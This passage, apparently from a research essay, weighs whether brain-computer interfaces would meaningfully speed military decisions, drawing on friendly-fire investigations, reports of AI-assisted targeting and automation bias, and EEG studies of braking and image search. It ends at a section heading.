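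American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts nine successes against ballistic missiles and two hits on friendly aircraft, which killed three aircrew.

The first of those aircraft was a British Tornado, descending toward its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defense allowed, and killed both men on board.

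The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognizing these missiles were far too broad. Engineers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's transponder had failed, probably because it had lost power, and its crew didn't know. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They also hadn't loaded one of the identification codes that coalition aircraft used.

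The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's reaction time was therefore not the problem. A brain link that made them half a second faster would have saved less than 1 percent of the minute they had, and launching earlier would have left slightly less time for the computer to reclassify the aircraft. A working connection to someone who knew where the Tornado was would have helped much more.

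Investigators disagree about the second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2. According to Central Command, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command center each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the center ordered two launches. According to Hawley, a director wanted only to ready the launchers and did not realize that they would fire automatically. He adds that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The Patriot missile searched for this nonexistent ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

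In both versions the people involved mistakenly believed there was a missile. A faster way to cancel the order might have helped, because an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but sending the order sooner would not have. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls this hindsight, and the director would first have had to doubt the track.

### Why the crews believed the machine

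Hawley (2007) blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, and traces it to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training did not incorporate the warnings. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that friendly aircraft had appeared as enemy missiles on the radars of a Patriot unit in Jordan in the months before the war, and that nobody had alerted other operators. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. An Army board criticized their training as "rote drills".

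The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached much the same conclusion. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that operators were "trained to trust the system's software," in a design suited to heavy missile attacks. The panel recommended giving operators more control over each engagement and including confusing situations and surprises in their training, neither of which depends on a faster interface.

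One consequence of the shootdowns does support the military argument. After the second, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of action. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Human approval can take too long, but here the delay would have come from sending a request up to another service and waiting for the answer, and a brain link for the operator who fires would barely shorten it.

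### Five minutes aboard the Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit its target after the crew ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), sailors had tagged both jets as "unknown" because they thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain then gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

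According to ARI, the Gettysburg's Aegis combat system can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. In this case, however, the captain made the decision to shoot. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists what the captain was missing. The data link between ships and aircraft and the system for identifying friendly aircraft had both failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed.

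U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. Five minutes gave the officers ample time to press a button, but they did not understand what was happening well enough to know that they should.

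A similar accident occurred in March 2026, when friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait during Iranian air attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. Later reports, summarized in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggest that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot responding to drones fired the missiles, but officials have not confirmed this. Without a published timeline, it is hard to say whether the shooter had too little time or too little information.

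Attack drones usually give defenders more time. A Shahed-type drone flying at 50 meters per second would take about 100 minutes to cover 300 kilometers. A crew may detect it late, but a single drone rarely forces anyone to decide within a second. In a mass raid like the one on the air base, software that assigns each interceptor to a drone can relieve some of the pressure on the crew.

### Choosing targets in Iran

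The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on February 28, 2026, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Maven Smart System supported almost all of the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes and ranks targets. Anthropic's AI model Claude added a layer of reasoning. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

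A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each. Fifty teams sharing the work evenly would each have had 72 minutes per target, and planners had probably chosen many targets before the war. The military does not appear to have published review times. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time operators had to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow, but he gives no figure.

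Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that, when reviewing targets in Gaza, they spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputes this account and says that its analysts examine targets independently. If the officers were right, they hurried because commanders wanted more targets, not because the enemy forced them to decide quickly. By the magazine's account, the army often struck these men at home, where many of them would still have been an hour later.

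The worst known error of the Iran war also involved a stationary target. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports attributed the error to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not released its findings. If those reports are correct, somebody needed a recent picture of the building and a reason to ask for one, and a faster way to approve the strike would not have provided either.

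Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged," and that AI which only copies current practice can speed up such errors. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, offers some evidence from an earlier campaign in Somalia, where it found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting. Other things may have changed at the same time, so this does not establish that AI caused the increase, but the investigation found no evidence that AI reduced harm.

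AI also removed some delays that had put people at risk. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that it cut the time needed to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The software sped up the steps before the information reached the pilot, while a brain link could speed up only what happens afterward.

### Eight seconds to plan, hours to check

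In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH that compared people with AI at planning. In the second, staff and software had to plan strikes on a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons they were given. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and their errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, are hard for a tired reviewer to spot. The US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rates the software as about as accurate as the staff.

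The AI did better in the third experiment. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, that it produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were workable. The comparison somewhat favors the machines because it uses the best of several tools but typical human performance, and because the simulation did not fully include weather. Even so, the gap is large, and developers had only weeks to build the tools.

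These results support the first step of the military argument, that people are now the slow part of planning. But most of the human delay is in reading and thinking. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of one company's solutions would need nearly 17 hours to review them. In practice, the officer will look at a short list that the software has ranked, and may well take the top one.

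That invites automation bias, and better software could make it worse. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited center for air power, says monotony, fatigue and long stable periods with few critical decisions make operators more complacent. A reviewer whose tool is right 97 percent of the time sees a bad plan only about once in every 33. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot shootdowns described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." JAPCC suggests giving operators tasks that keep them alert.

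### Where half a second would count

The table compares the time in each case with an assumed saving of half a second from a brain link.

| Decision | Time | Who decides | Half a second as a share | What was scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a cruise missile | About 10 seconds within range (estimate) | The gun, once the crew sets it to automatic | 5% | Time |
| USS Carney against a ballistic missile | 9 to 20 seconds (commander's account) | The crew and the ship's computers | 2.5–6% | Time |
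| Lavender target review | About 20 seconds (officers' accounts, disputed) | An officer, on a machine's proposal | 2.5% | Time to think, which commanders could have allowed |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About 1 minute | The crew, on the computer's classification | 0.8% | Information |
| Ceasing fire on the Gettysburg | Almost 5 minutes without an order | Officers | 0.2% | Information and coordination |
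| A strike plan made by hand in DASH | About 19 minutes | Staff | 0.04% | Time to think |

A faster interface could help in the first two rows, mainly when someone already understands the situation and only has to act. Examples are aborting a missile in flight and working through a long queue of simple targets, where half a second saved on each adds up. Against very fast missiles or hostile data packets, a person is too slow even with a neural link, so advance orders are the only way to keep human authority. In the other rows, people needed better information or more time to think.

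Half a second does not seem to have decided the outcome of any of the shootdowns. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators mostly write about weapons that fired by mistake. Navies also switch their guns to automatic to avoid losing ships because an operator reacted too slowly, so there are few cases of slow operators to study.

Supporters of brain links can reply that weapons will get faster, and that decisions which now take a minute will soon take seconds. That is probably true of some decisions, but a link does not shorten the time a person needs to judge a target. Once a faster weapon leaves less time than that, an officer with a link will also be too late.

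## How much reaction time brain signals can save

The comparisons so far assume that a brain link saves half a second, which is probably generous. In the best-known measurement, brain and muscle signals saved about 0.13 seconds when drivers braked hard in a simulator. Some later studies report leads of 0.6 seconds or even a full second, but those figures mostly measure something other than time saved.

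### The stages of a reaction

Emergency braking is a convenient test because it is quick and easy to time. When the car ahead brakes, the driver sees its brake lights, recognizes the danger, decides to brake, prepares to move the leg and then moves it. Several of these stages are detectable in the EEG, as Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues explain in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (2016).

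Liang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving*, timed such signals in ten graduate students at China's National University of Defense Technology. The students took 763 milliseconds on average to start pressing the brake. Counting from the brake light, their reactions went roughly as follows:

| Stage | Sign of it | Approximate time after the brake light | Can a BCI skip it? |
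|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the light | A negative wave toward the back of the head | 160 ms | No |
| Recognizing that it matters | The P300 | Peaks at 460 ms | No |
| Choosing to brake | No agreed sign | Unknown | Only by acting before the driver has chosen |
| Preparing the movement | The readiness potential | Starts at 360 ms, peaks at 660 ms | In part |
| Moving the foot | Muscle activity, then pedal movement | The brake pedal moves at 763 ms | Yes |

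The stages overlap, since the brain starts preparing to move the leg before the P300 has peaked. A BCI saves time at the end of the sequence, and could act about 400 milliseconds before the pedal moved if it detected the very start of the preparation. A detector that responded to the P300 alone could sometimes act sooner, but it would be reacting to the driver's surprise, and the driver might be about to swerve rather than brake.

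Braking also favors the BCI because the driver has to move a foot from one pedal to another. A BCI would likely save less time for an officer whose finger already rests on a button, because the officer has much less movement to make. A simple button press takes a quarter of a second, and most of that time is spent seeing the signal and starting the response.

### The Berlin braking experiments

In 2011 Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin put 18 people in a driving simulator. Each drove 20 meters behind a computer-controlled car at 100 kilometers per hour for three 45-minute blocks. Every 20 to 40 seconds the lead car braked sharply, and the driver had to brake at once to avoid a crash. Blankertz and colleagues, who include Haufe, report that the team recorded EEG from 64 places on the scalp, but TU Berlin's notes on the data list 59, plus two channels for eye movements. Sensors on the right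 leg picked up muscle activity, and the simulator logged both pedals.

The researchers trained software to tell emergency braking from normal driving, then compared a version that used all the signals with one that used only the pedals. The full version detected emergency braking about 130 milliseconds earlier, which at that speed shortens the stopping distance by 3.66 meters. Drivers took 660 milliseconds on average to react, according to Scientific American's *Fast Brake*, so the full version saved about a fifth of the reaction time.

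The 130 milliseconds is an average over many detector settings, as Haufe explained in *Put the brakes on using your brain power* (2011). A detector that acts on weaker evidence saves more time but makes more mistakes. Haufe credited the gain mainly to EEG and less to the leg sensors. The figure is also an estimate, because the team ran a simple detector on recordings as though the data were arriving live, and no car braked in response to a brain signal.

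The results held up outside the laboratory. Haufe, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving*, repeated the experiment with 20 people in a real car on a closed test track. They found similar brain signals and a similar time advantage over pedal signals, even when drivers did a listening task that imitated a passenger talking. This is good evidence that the effect is real, though a closed track lacks the cyclists and confusing junctions of an ordinary street.

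Vecchiato's 2021 review, *Hybrid Systems to Boost EEG-Based Real-Time Action Decoding in Car Driving Scenarios*, reports detection in the road test at around 300 milliseconds before braking. This does not necessarily conflict with a gain of about 130 milliseconds. The 300 milliseconds is measured back from the moment of braking, while the 130 is the gain over a weaker detector that could already register the driver's foot coming off the gas.

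### False alarms

At its best setting, the 2011 system would have braked wrongly almost twice an hour, according to Science News. The lead car in the simulator braked about 120 times an hour, so false alarms were few by comparison, but real emergencies are far rarer. A driver who had one emergency every 100 hours would get nearly 200 false alarms for each real one. Raja Parasuraman, a cognitive neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that most people would not accept even a 1 percent false-alarm rate. He also worried that drivers would rely on the system and watch the road less carefully.

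Some false alarms occur when drivers change their minds. A driver may see a hazard, get ready to brake and then decide that swerving is safer. Benjamin Blankertz, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that the team could not tell from the brain signal where the "point of no return" was. The detector could respond only once the driver was clearly committed to braking, but by then the foot might already be moving.

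The same error rate would be a serious problem on a weapon. The frigate captain's order lets the gun fire automatically for 40 minutes. At two false alarms an hour, a brain link that could only stop the gun would wrongly stop it about once in that time, perhaps as a missile approached, and a link that could fire the gun would fire about one shot that nobody had ordered. Nobody knows whether officers would have the same false alarm rate as drivers, so a navy would have to measure it before connecting a link to a weapon.

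### Why later studies report longer leads

*Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving* (Nguyen and Chung, 2019) reports detecting braking about 600 milliseconds before it began, with 91 percent accuracy. Ten people drove a simulated truck at about 100 kilometers per hour while pedestrians and animals ran into the road. The researchers labeled the EEG from a fixed period before the driver braked as "braking intention" and trained software to distinguish it from normal driving. They tried periods from 200 to 1,000 milliseconds, and 600 gave the best score.

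That result shows that brain activity differs from that of normal driving at some point in the last 600 milliseconds before braking, but not that the software could reliably sound the alarm at the start of that period. The drivers took 880 milliseconds on average to brake, so an alarm 600 milliseconds earlier would come only 280 milliseconds after the pedestrian appeared. The driver would barely have had time to recognize the danger, let alone choose a response.

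The accuracy is probably too high as well. Nguyen and Chung cut the recordings into heavily overlapping one-second samples, then mixed them before dividing them into training and validation sets. The software could therefore be validated on samples nearly identical to ones it had trained on. In a live test, it averaged 90.8 percent accuracy, but Nguyen and Chung did not report how early it detected braking or how often it raised false alarms. It made 16 classifications a second, so if 9 percent were wrong and the errors were evenly spread, it would make more than one mistake every second.

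Liang and colleagues used a stricter test, training their software on the first half of each session and testing it on the second. The best program detected 63 percent of emergency brakings 200 milliseconds before the pedal moved, and 38 percent of its alarms were false. They concluded this was not good enough for practical use. Performance improved closer to the pedal press, when there was less time left to save.

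Their study's results on gentle braking matter more for commanders. The students also braked gently whenever they felt like it, with no brake light to prompt them, and the software could hardly tell this from normal driving. On a scale that combines missed detections with false ones, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.17 at 200 milliseconds, against 0.65 for emergency braking. A decision that forms gradually leaves a much weaker trace in the brain than the large, well-timed response to a sudden flash. An officer who thinks for ten seconds and then calls off an attack may be more like the student who brakes gently.

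Vecchiato also describes a study of steering, in which software predicted roughly three-quarters of lane changes on a simulated highway about 800 milliseconds ahead. Drivers plan lane changes in advance, so there is more preparation to detect than when they brake for a pedestrian who suddenly appears.

The longest recent lead time comes from a study on public roads. In *Mind2Drive*, Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues (2026) recorded four people driving a small electric car around Durham, England, in 32 sessions. Their best program predicted whether the car would go straight, turn left or turn right with about 90 percent accuracy, and was almost as accurate one second ahead. But the researchers labeled every moment of the drive by what the car was doing, instead of timing the predictions from the start of each turn. For most of a four-second turn, a prediction made one second ahead would come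 after the car had started turning, so much of the task was to recognize a turn in progress.

Two other details cast doubt on the 90 percent. In a preliminary comparison, accuracy averaged 37 percent when the researchers trained the software on the earlier part of each session and tested it on the rest, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three actions. It rose to 74 percent when they split each type of maneuver separately between training and testing. Standard methods for removing eye and muscle signals also made the predictions much worse. Alosaimi and colleagues suspect that these methods removed useful brain activity, but the software may instead have learned from how drivers move their eyes and heads around a turn, which a camera could record more easily.

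In *EEG-Based Emergency Braking Intensity Prediction Using Blind Source Separation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) take on the more modest task of predicting how hard a driver will be braking 200 milliseconds later. They use Haufe's 2011 recordings and a new simulator study with 14 people. They chose 200 milliseconds because the connection between brain activity and braking was weaker at 300 and 400. Their program also uses the driver's recent braking, so its predictions are not based on brain activity alone.

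The study closest to a military task is *Neural Signature and Decoding of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operators in Emergency Scenarios* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which eight people watched videos from a drone flying through underground parking lots and were asked to press a key when it was about to hit something. A live system detected the emergencies from EEG with over 88 percent accuracy, 432 milliseconds after they began. To calculate how much time this saved, one would also need to know when the person would have pressed the key. The participants also knew what was coming, because they were watching recorded flights in which a safe clip was always followed by a dangerous one.

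| Study | Reported time | What it measures | Live or recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haufe's simulator study, 2011 | 130 ms | Gain over a detector that had only the pedals | Recorded |
| Nguyen and Chung | 600 ms | The labeled period that gave the best score | Both, but no lead time from the live test |
| Liang and colleagues | 200 ms | A test point chosen before the pedal moved | Recorded |
| Liu and colleagues | 432 ms | Delay after the emergency began | Live |
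| Alosaimi and colleagues | 1,000 ms | How far ahead the software predicted the car's motion, including turns in progress | Recorded |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 ms | How far ahead the software predicted braking force | Recorded |

Only the 2011 figure comes from a direct comparison between a system that reads signals from the body and one that responds only to the pedals, so it is the best available estimate of the time saved, even though it is the oldest and smallest figure.

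### What 130 milliseconds is worth in combat

A missile flying at 1,000 meters per second covers 130 meters in the 130 milliseconds that a brain signal saves. In a 30-second engagement, that saving is 0.4 percent of the total time. If an officer learned at a random moment in those 30 seconds that the target was a friendly aircraft, the faster signal would save it in about one case in 230, when the news came too late for the button but early enough for the brain link.

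The measured figure also weakens the earlier examples. With the link, the officer at the air base could handle 41 drones or 45 cruise missiles, down from the earlier estimates of 44 and 80. On the frigate, the window in which the link could save the damaged jet would shrink from half a second to 0.13 seconds.

Even these figures leave out any delay added by the link itself. Liu and colleagues' drone system checked the EEG every 200 milliseconds and raised an alarm only after two positive results in a row, to reduce false alarms. Waiting for the second result takes longer than the 130 milliseconds the Berlin system saved. Faster computers can shorten the interval between checks, but the software still has to collect enough of a noisy signal to give a reliable result.

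Supporters of brain links can reasonably answer that better sensors will detect intentions earlier and more reliably. This would bring the time saved closer to its limit, which is about 400 milliseconds for a driver's foot and less for a finger on a button. The officer would still need just as long to judge the target.

Keeping an officer's attention on the task could save nearly as much time as reading the officer's brain. In *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2022), 30 people braked for pedestrians in a simulator while doing other tasks. A listening task slowed their braking by 67 milliseconds, a visual one by 107 and a demanding mental puzzle by 126. If officers are similar, a quieter control room or a simpler display might save nearly as much time as the Berlin system, without an electrode cap.

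### How cars solved the problem

Carmakers have mostly dealt with drivers' slow reactions by letting the car brake on its own. Radar and cameras measure the gap to the vehicle ahead and how quickly it is closing, and the car brakes if a crash is imminent. Some cars could already do this in 2011, but the systems that Haufe's team hoped to improve waited for the driver to touch the brake pedal before braking fully. The team proposed replacing that touch with an earlier signal from the brain.

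Regulators have since mandated automatic emergency braking that uses the car's own sensors, without requiring the car to detect what the driver intends. The European Union's General Safety Regulation has required automatic emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, issued in 2024, gives manufacturers until September 2029 to ensure that nearly all new cars and light trucks can avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour (100 kilometers per hour, the speed used in the Berlin simulator).

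At that speed, a car travels 18 meters during the driver's 660-millisecond reaction. Using the driver's brain signal to trigger the brakes saves less than four of those meters. A car that brakes by itself can save most of them, losing only the distance it travels while its sensors and computer respond. Automatic braking also works when the driver is looking at a phone and has formed no intention to brake.

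Automatic braking is a form of deciding earlier: engineers and regulators settle in advance when the car should brake, and the driver controls the car the rest of the time. It works partly because stopping is usually the safe choice, although a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision. Firing a weapon is different, since a mistaken shot may kill someone. The closest military equivalent would be a gun that automatically holds fire when its sensors detect a friendly aircraft.

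Brain signals might still help when a person notices something the sensors miss. Haufe expected any commercial version to work alongside other driver-assistance technology, to limit the harm from false alarms. Liang and colleagues likewise suggest combining EEG with information from outside the car. If the car brakes only when both the driver's brain signals and the radar indicate danger, false alarms should become much rarer. But in that case the radar has already detected the obstacle, so the car could have braked without the driver.

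When the damaged jet approaches the frigate, only the officer who hears the pilot's call knows that the jet is not a missile. A system that needed sensor confirmation before stopping would not act on the officer's signal. A system that stopped on the brain signal alone could save the jet, but it would also stop for every false alarm.

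## Detecting targets from brain signals before the analyst is aware of them

The braking studies were meant to save a fraction of a second on one reaction. Around the same time, DARPA funded work on using brain signals to search satellite images for things like missile sites, which could save minutes per image. The evidence that this saves time is fairly good, though the published figure is probably too high. DARPA's managers also said that an analyst's brain detects a target before the analyst is aware of it, but the evidence for this is weak.

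### How the search works

In one of the DARPA-funded experiments, Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid image analysis using neural signals*, had seven military analysts look for surface-to-air missile sites. Each satellite image covered more than 200 square kilometers on average. The search went like this:

1. Software cut the image into clips, each showing a square about 300 meters on a side.
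2. A screen showed the clips one after another in the same place, ten a second, in bursts of about five seconds. This is rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP).
3. A cap with 32 electrodes recorded the analyst's EEG. The analyst also pressed a key on seeing a missile site.
4. A classifier scored each clip by how closely the response to it resembled the analyst's earlier responses to known targets.
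5. The software drew the scores on the original image as a map of hotspots, and the analyst could zoom in to check them.

An image of 200 square kilometers makes about 2,200 clips, which take less than four minutes to show. Classification is hard because the response to a target measures 1 to 10 microvolts, while the rest of the EEG can reach 100. Researchers usually repeat a stimulus many times and average the responses, but repeating every clip would use up the time the method saves. Mathan's team instead showed each clip once and combined the signals from all the electrodes.

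### What the P300 shows

The main signal in these systems is the P300, which shows that a clip was relevant to the analyst's task but not what the clip contained. *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor* (Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues, 2010) describes a DARPA-funded system that detects when a person recognizes something of interest but does not try to work out what the person saw.

The method is flexible because the brain signal is much the same for different kinds of target. Another DARPA team, in San Diego, trained its software on two analysts' responses to airplanes and then used it to find helipads, without a clear loss of accuracy. But the similarity also makes it hard to tell targets apart from the signal. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI*, asked 43 people to watch for two kinds of aircraft, civil and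 non-civil. From EEG alone, the software put only about 57 percent of the aircraft images in the right category. Adding eye tracking raised this to 59 percent.

Detection is also less accurate when non-targets resemble targets. At the US Army Research Laboratory, Marathe, Ries and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, showed 17 people scenes of a simulated desert city and told them to look for anyone carrying a weapon. When the researchers added unarmed people to some scenes, the brain response to them fell between the responses to armed people and to empty streets, and the software misclassified many of the images. The participants also made more than twice as many errors on the armed targets.

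The signal also depends on the person recognizing the target. In *Through A Scanner Quickly*, Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues tested 12 airport screeners on X-rays of luggage. A type of weapon with a typical appearance produced a clear P300, but a type that varied in appearance produced none. Even when weapons of the varied type were shown from the better angle, the screeners answered correctly on only 39 percent of trials. If an enemy disguises a missile site well enough to fool the analyst, the EEG will therefore probably miss it too.

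Detecting a target does not settle whether attacking it would be lawful. An analyst who is looking for helipads will respond to one on a hospital roof much as to one at an army base. Proportionality depends on who is nearby and what the attack would achieve, and a clip shown for a tenth of a second leaves no time to weigh either. Cutting up the image also removes context that experts rely on. The San Diego team gave the example of a nuclear power plant, which may look like any other building from above until the analyst follows the power lines to it.

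### Three analysts in San Diego

The San Diego team belonged to DARPA's Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts program, which began in 2005. Makeig (2007), in *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team*, describes a test with three analysts from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite imagery for the US government. They searched for helipads in clips shown at 12 a second. After each burst of about four seconds, they pressed a button to report no target, one target or more than one.

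The team measured accuracy as the chance that the system would score a random clip with a target above a random clip without one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy averaged 88 percent across all bursts, and 67 percent within bursts that contained a target and the analyst had judged correctly.

The button probably explains much of the difference. If the analyst reported an empty burst, the software gave every clip in it a score of zero, whatever the EEG showed. Most bursts were empty, so the analysts' answers alone could rule out most of the image. The EEG was needed to identify which of the 49 clips in a burst had caught the analyst's attention, and it did this only moderately better than guessing. The test was also harder than the team's earlier ones, because many clips cut off part of a helipad and some bursts contained several helipads. The classifier had scored above 90 percent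 on the same kind of burst when the targets were whole airplanes.

On average, the system reduced about 16,700 clips to about 3,150, which included 99 of the 111 helipads. An analyst could then skip four-fifths of the image, but 97 percent of the remaining clips would be false alarms. The test does not show how much time this would save. The analysts also searched another area by ordinary means for comparison, but the team had not understood that it needed to run this part and prepared it at the last minute. Makeig calls the resulting speeds unrepresentative.

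### How much time the search saved

Mathan and colleagues made a better comparison. Their analysts covered 0.86 square kilometers a second with RSVP and 0.15 with an ordinary pan-and-zoom program. That is nearly six times as fast, although Trumbo and colleagues cite the work as showing a roughly fivefold saving. The analysts found 96 percent of the targets with RSVP and 87 percent without it, and averaged 3.9 false alarms with RSVP and 0.8 without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

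The sixfold figure appears to exclude the pauses between bursts and the time the analysts needed to zoom in on hotspots. Six analysts saw ten clips a second, and the seventh, who had struggled in training, saw one every 150 milliseconds. Those rates average exactly 0.86 square kilometers a second if one counts only the time that clips were on the screen. In San Diego, the clips took about 23 minutes to show but the sessions lasted 41. If pauses slowed Mathan's analysts by the same proportion, they were a little over three times as fast as with the ordinary program, not counting the time they spent zooming in on hotspots.

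*Brainwaves Boost Intelligence* (Seffers) reports that Todd Hughes, the program's later manager, anticipated that the method could at least double an analyst's speed. His estimate was more cautious than the program documents, which claimed an improvement of at least 600 percent in a test with 12 analysts.

Some of the gain comes from the display alone. Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, gave students 3.6 seconds to find a target among 24 similar shapes. The students, who wore no EEG caps, found it 63 percent of the time when they saw the whole picture and 70 percent when they saw it piece by piece. The researchers think that people searching a whole picture waste time on unhelpful eye movements, while a stream of pieces makes them look at every part.

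### "Three times faster"

Amy Kruse, who managed the program at its start, made its best-known claim in a 2005 speech. According to *Mind Meld for Sat Sort*, Kruse said that an analyst's brain registers a discovery long before the analyst is aware of it, and so can signal it "three times faster than the analyst can respond."

Comparing the timing of brain responses and button presses can produce a ratio like that. In an earlier study by Mathan's team, brain responses to targets began to differ from responses to other clips at about 150 milliseconds. People in the Army experiment took a median of 515 milliseconds to press a button when they saw someone with a weapon, a little over three times as long.

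But software cannot identify a single target from the first 150 milliseconds. Makeig notes that one well-known result, a difference at about 130 milliseconds, appeared only in the average of hundreds of trials. To classify one clip, the San Diego system used 800 milliseconds of EEG after the clip appeared, and Sajda and colleagues used one second. A person would usually have pressed the button before the computer finished recording that much EEG. The San Diego software then took up to 2.5 seconds to score each burst.

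A brain signal that comes before the button press does not necessarily come before awareness, because a finger takes time to move. The San Diego team tried to use EEG to find targets that an analyst's brain had detected but the analyst had not reported. This produced too many false alarms, so the software ignored the EEG from bursts the analyst called empty. The same group later had more success with volunteers and clearer airplane targets, when its classifier often picked out airplanes in bursts the volunteers had reported as empty. But the volunteers answered only after each burst had ended, so some may have noticed an airplane and then forgotten it or doubted what they saw.

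A better-supported advantage of EEG is that it can show which clip the analyst responded to. At 12 clips a second, a button press that takes 515 milliseconds comes while the sixth clip after the target is on the screen. If the next press takes 100 milliseconds longer, it falls on the seventh. The timing of the brain's response varies less, so the computer can match it to a clip more accurately. Sajda and colleagues add that not having to press a button may make the task less tiring and may make people less inclined to overanalyze what they see.

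### From 810 false alarms an hour to five

DARPA's second program, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS), was for soldiers on watch. The agency's account, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), describes a kit with a 120-megapixel camera on a tripod, software that picks out possible threats, and an EEG cap. The software showed the soldier about ten images a second, and the soldier's brain signals indicated which images mattered.

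In tests that presented 2,304 target events an hour, the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding a person wearing the cap reduced this to five. The system found 91 percent of the targets, and adding a commercial radar raised this to 100 percent. According to MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012), the participants reviewed footage from military test sites, so the results did not come from soldiers on real guard duty.

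Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012) compares the 91 percent with 53 percent for more traditional camera systems. But the system also had a better camera and new software, so the comparison is weak evidence of the EEG's contribution. The fall in false alarms is more informative because it came from adding a person to the same camera and software. It shows that people are good at rejecting the software's false alarms, though they might have done so just as well by pressing a button.

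### The same person with a button

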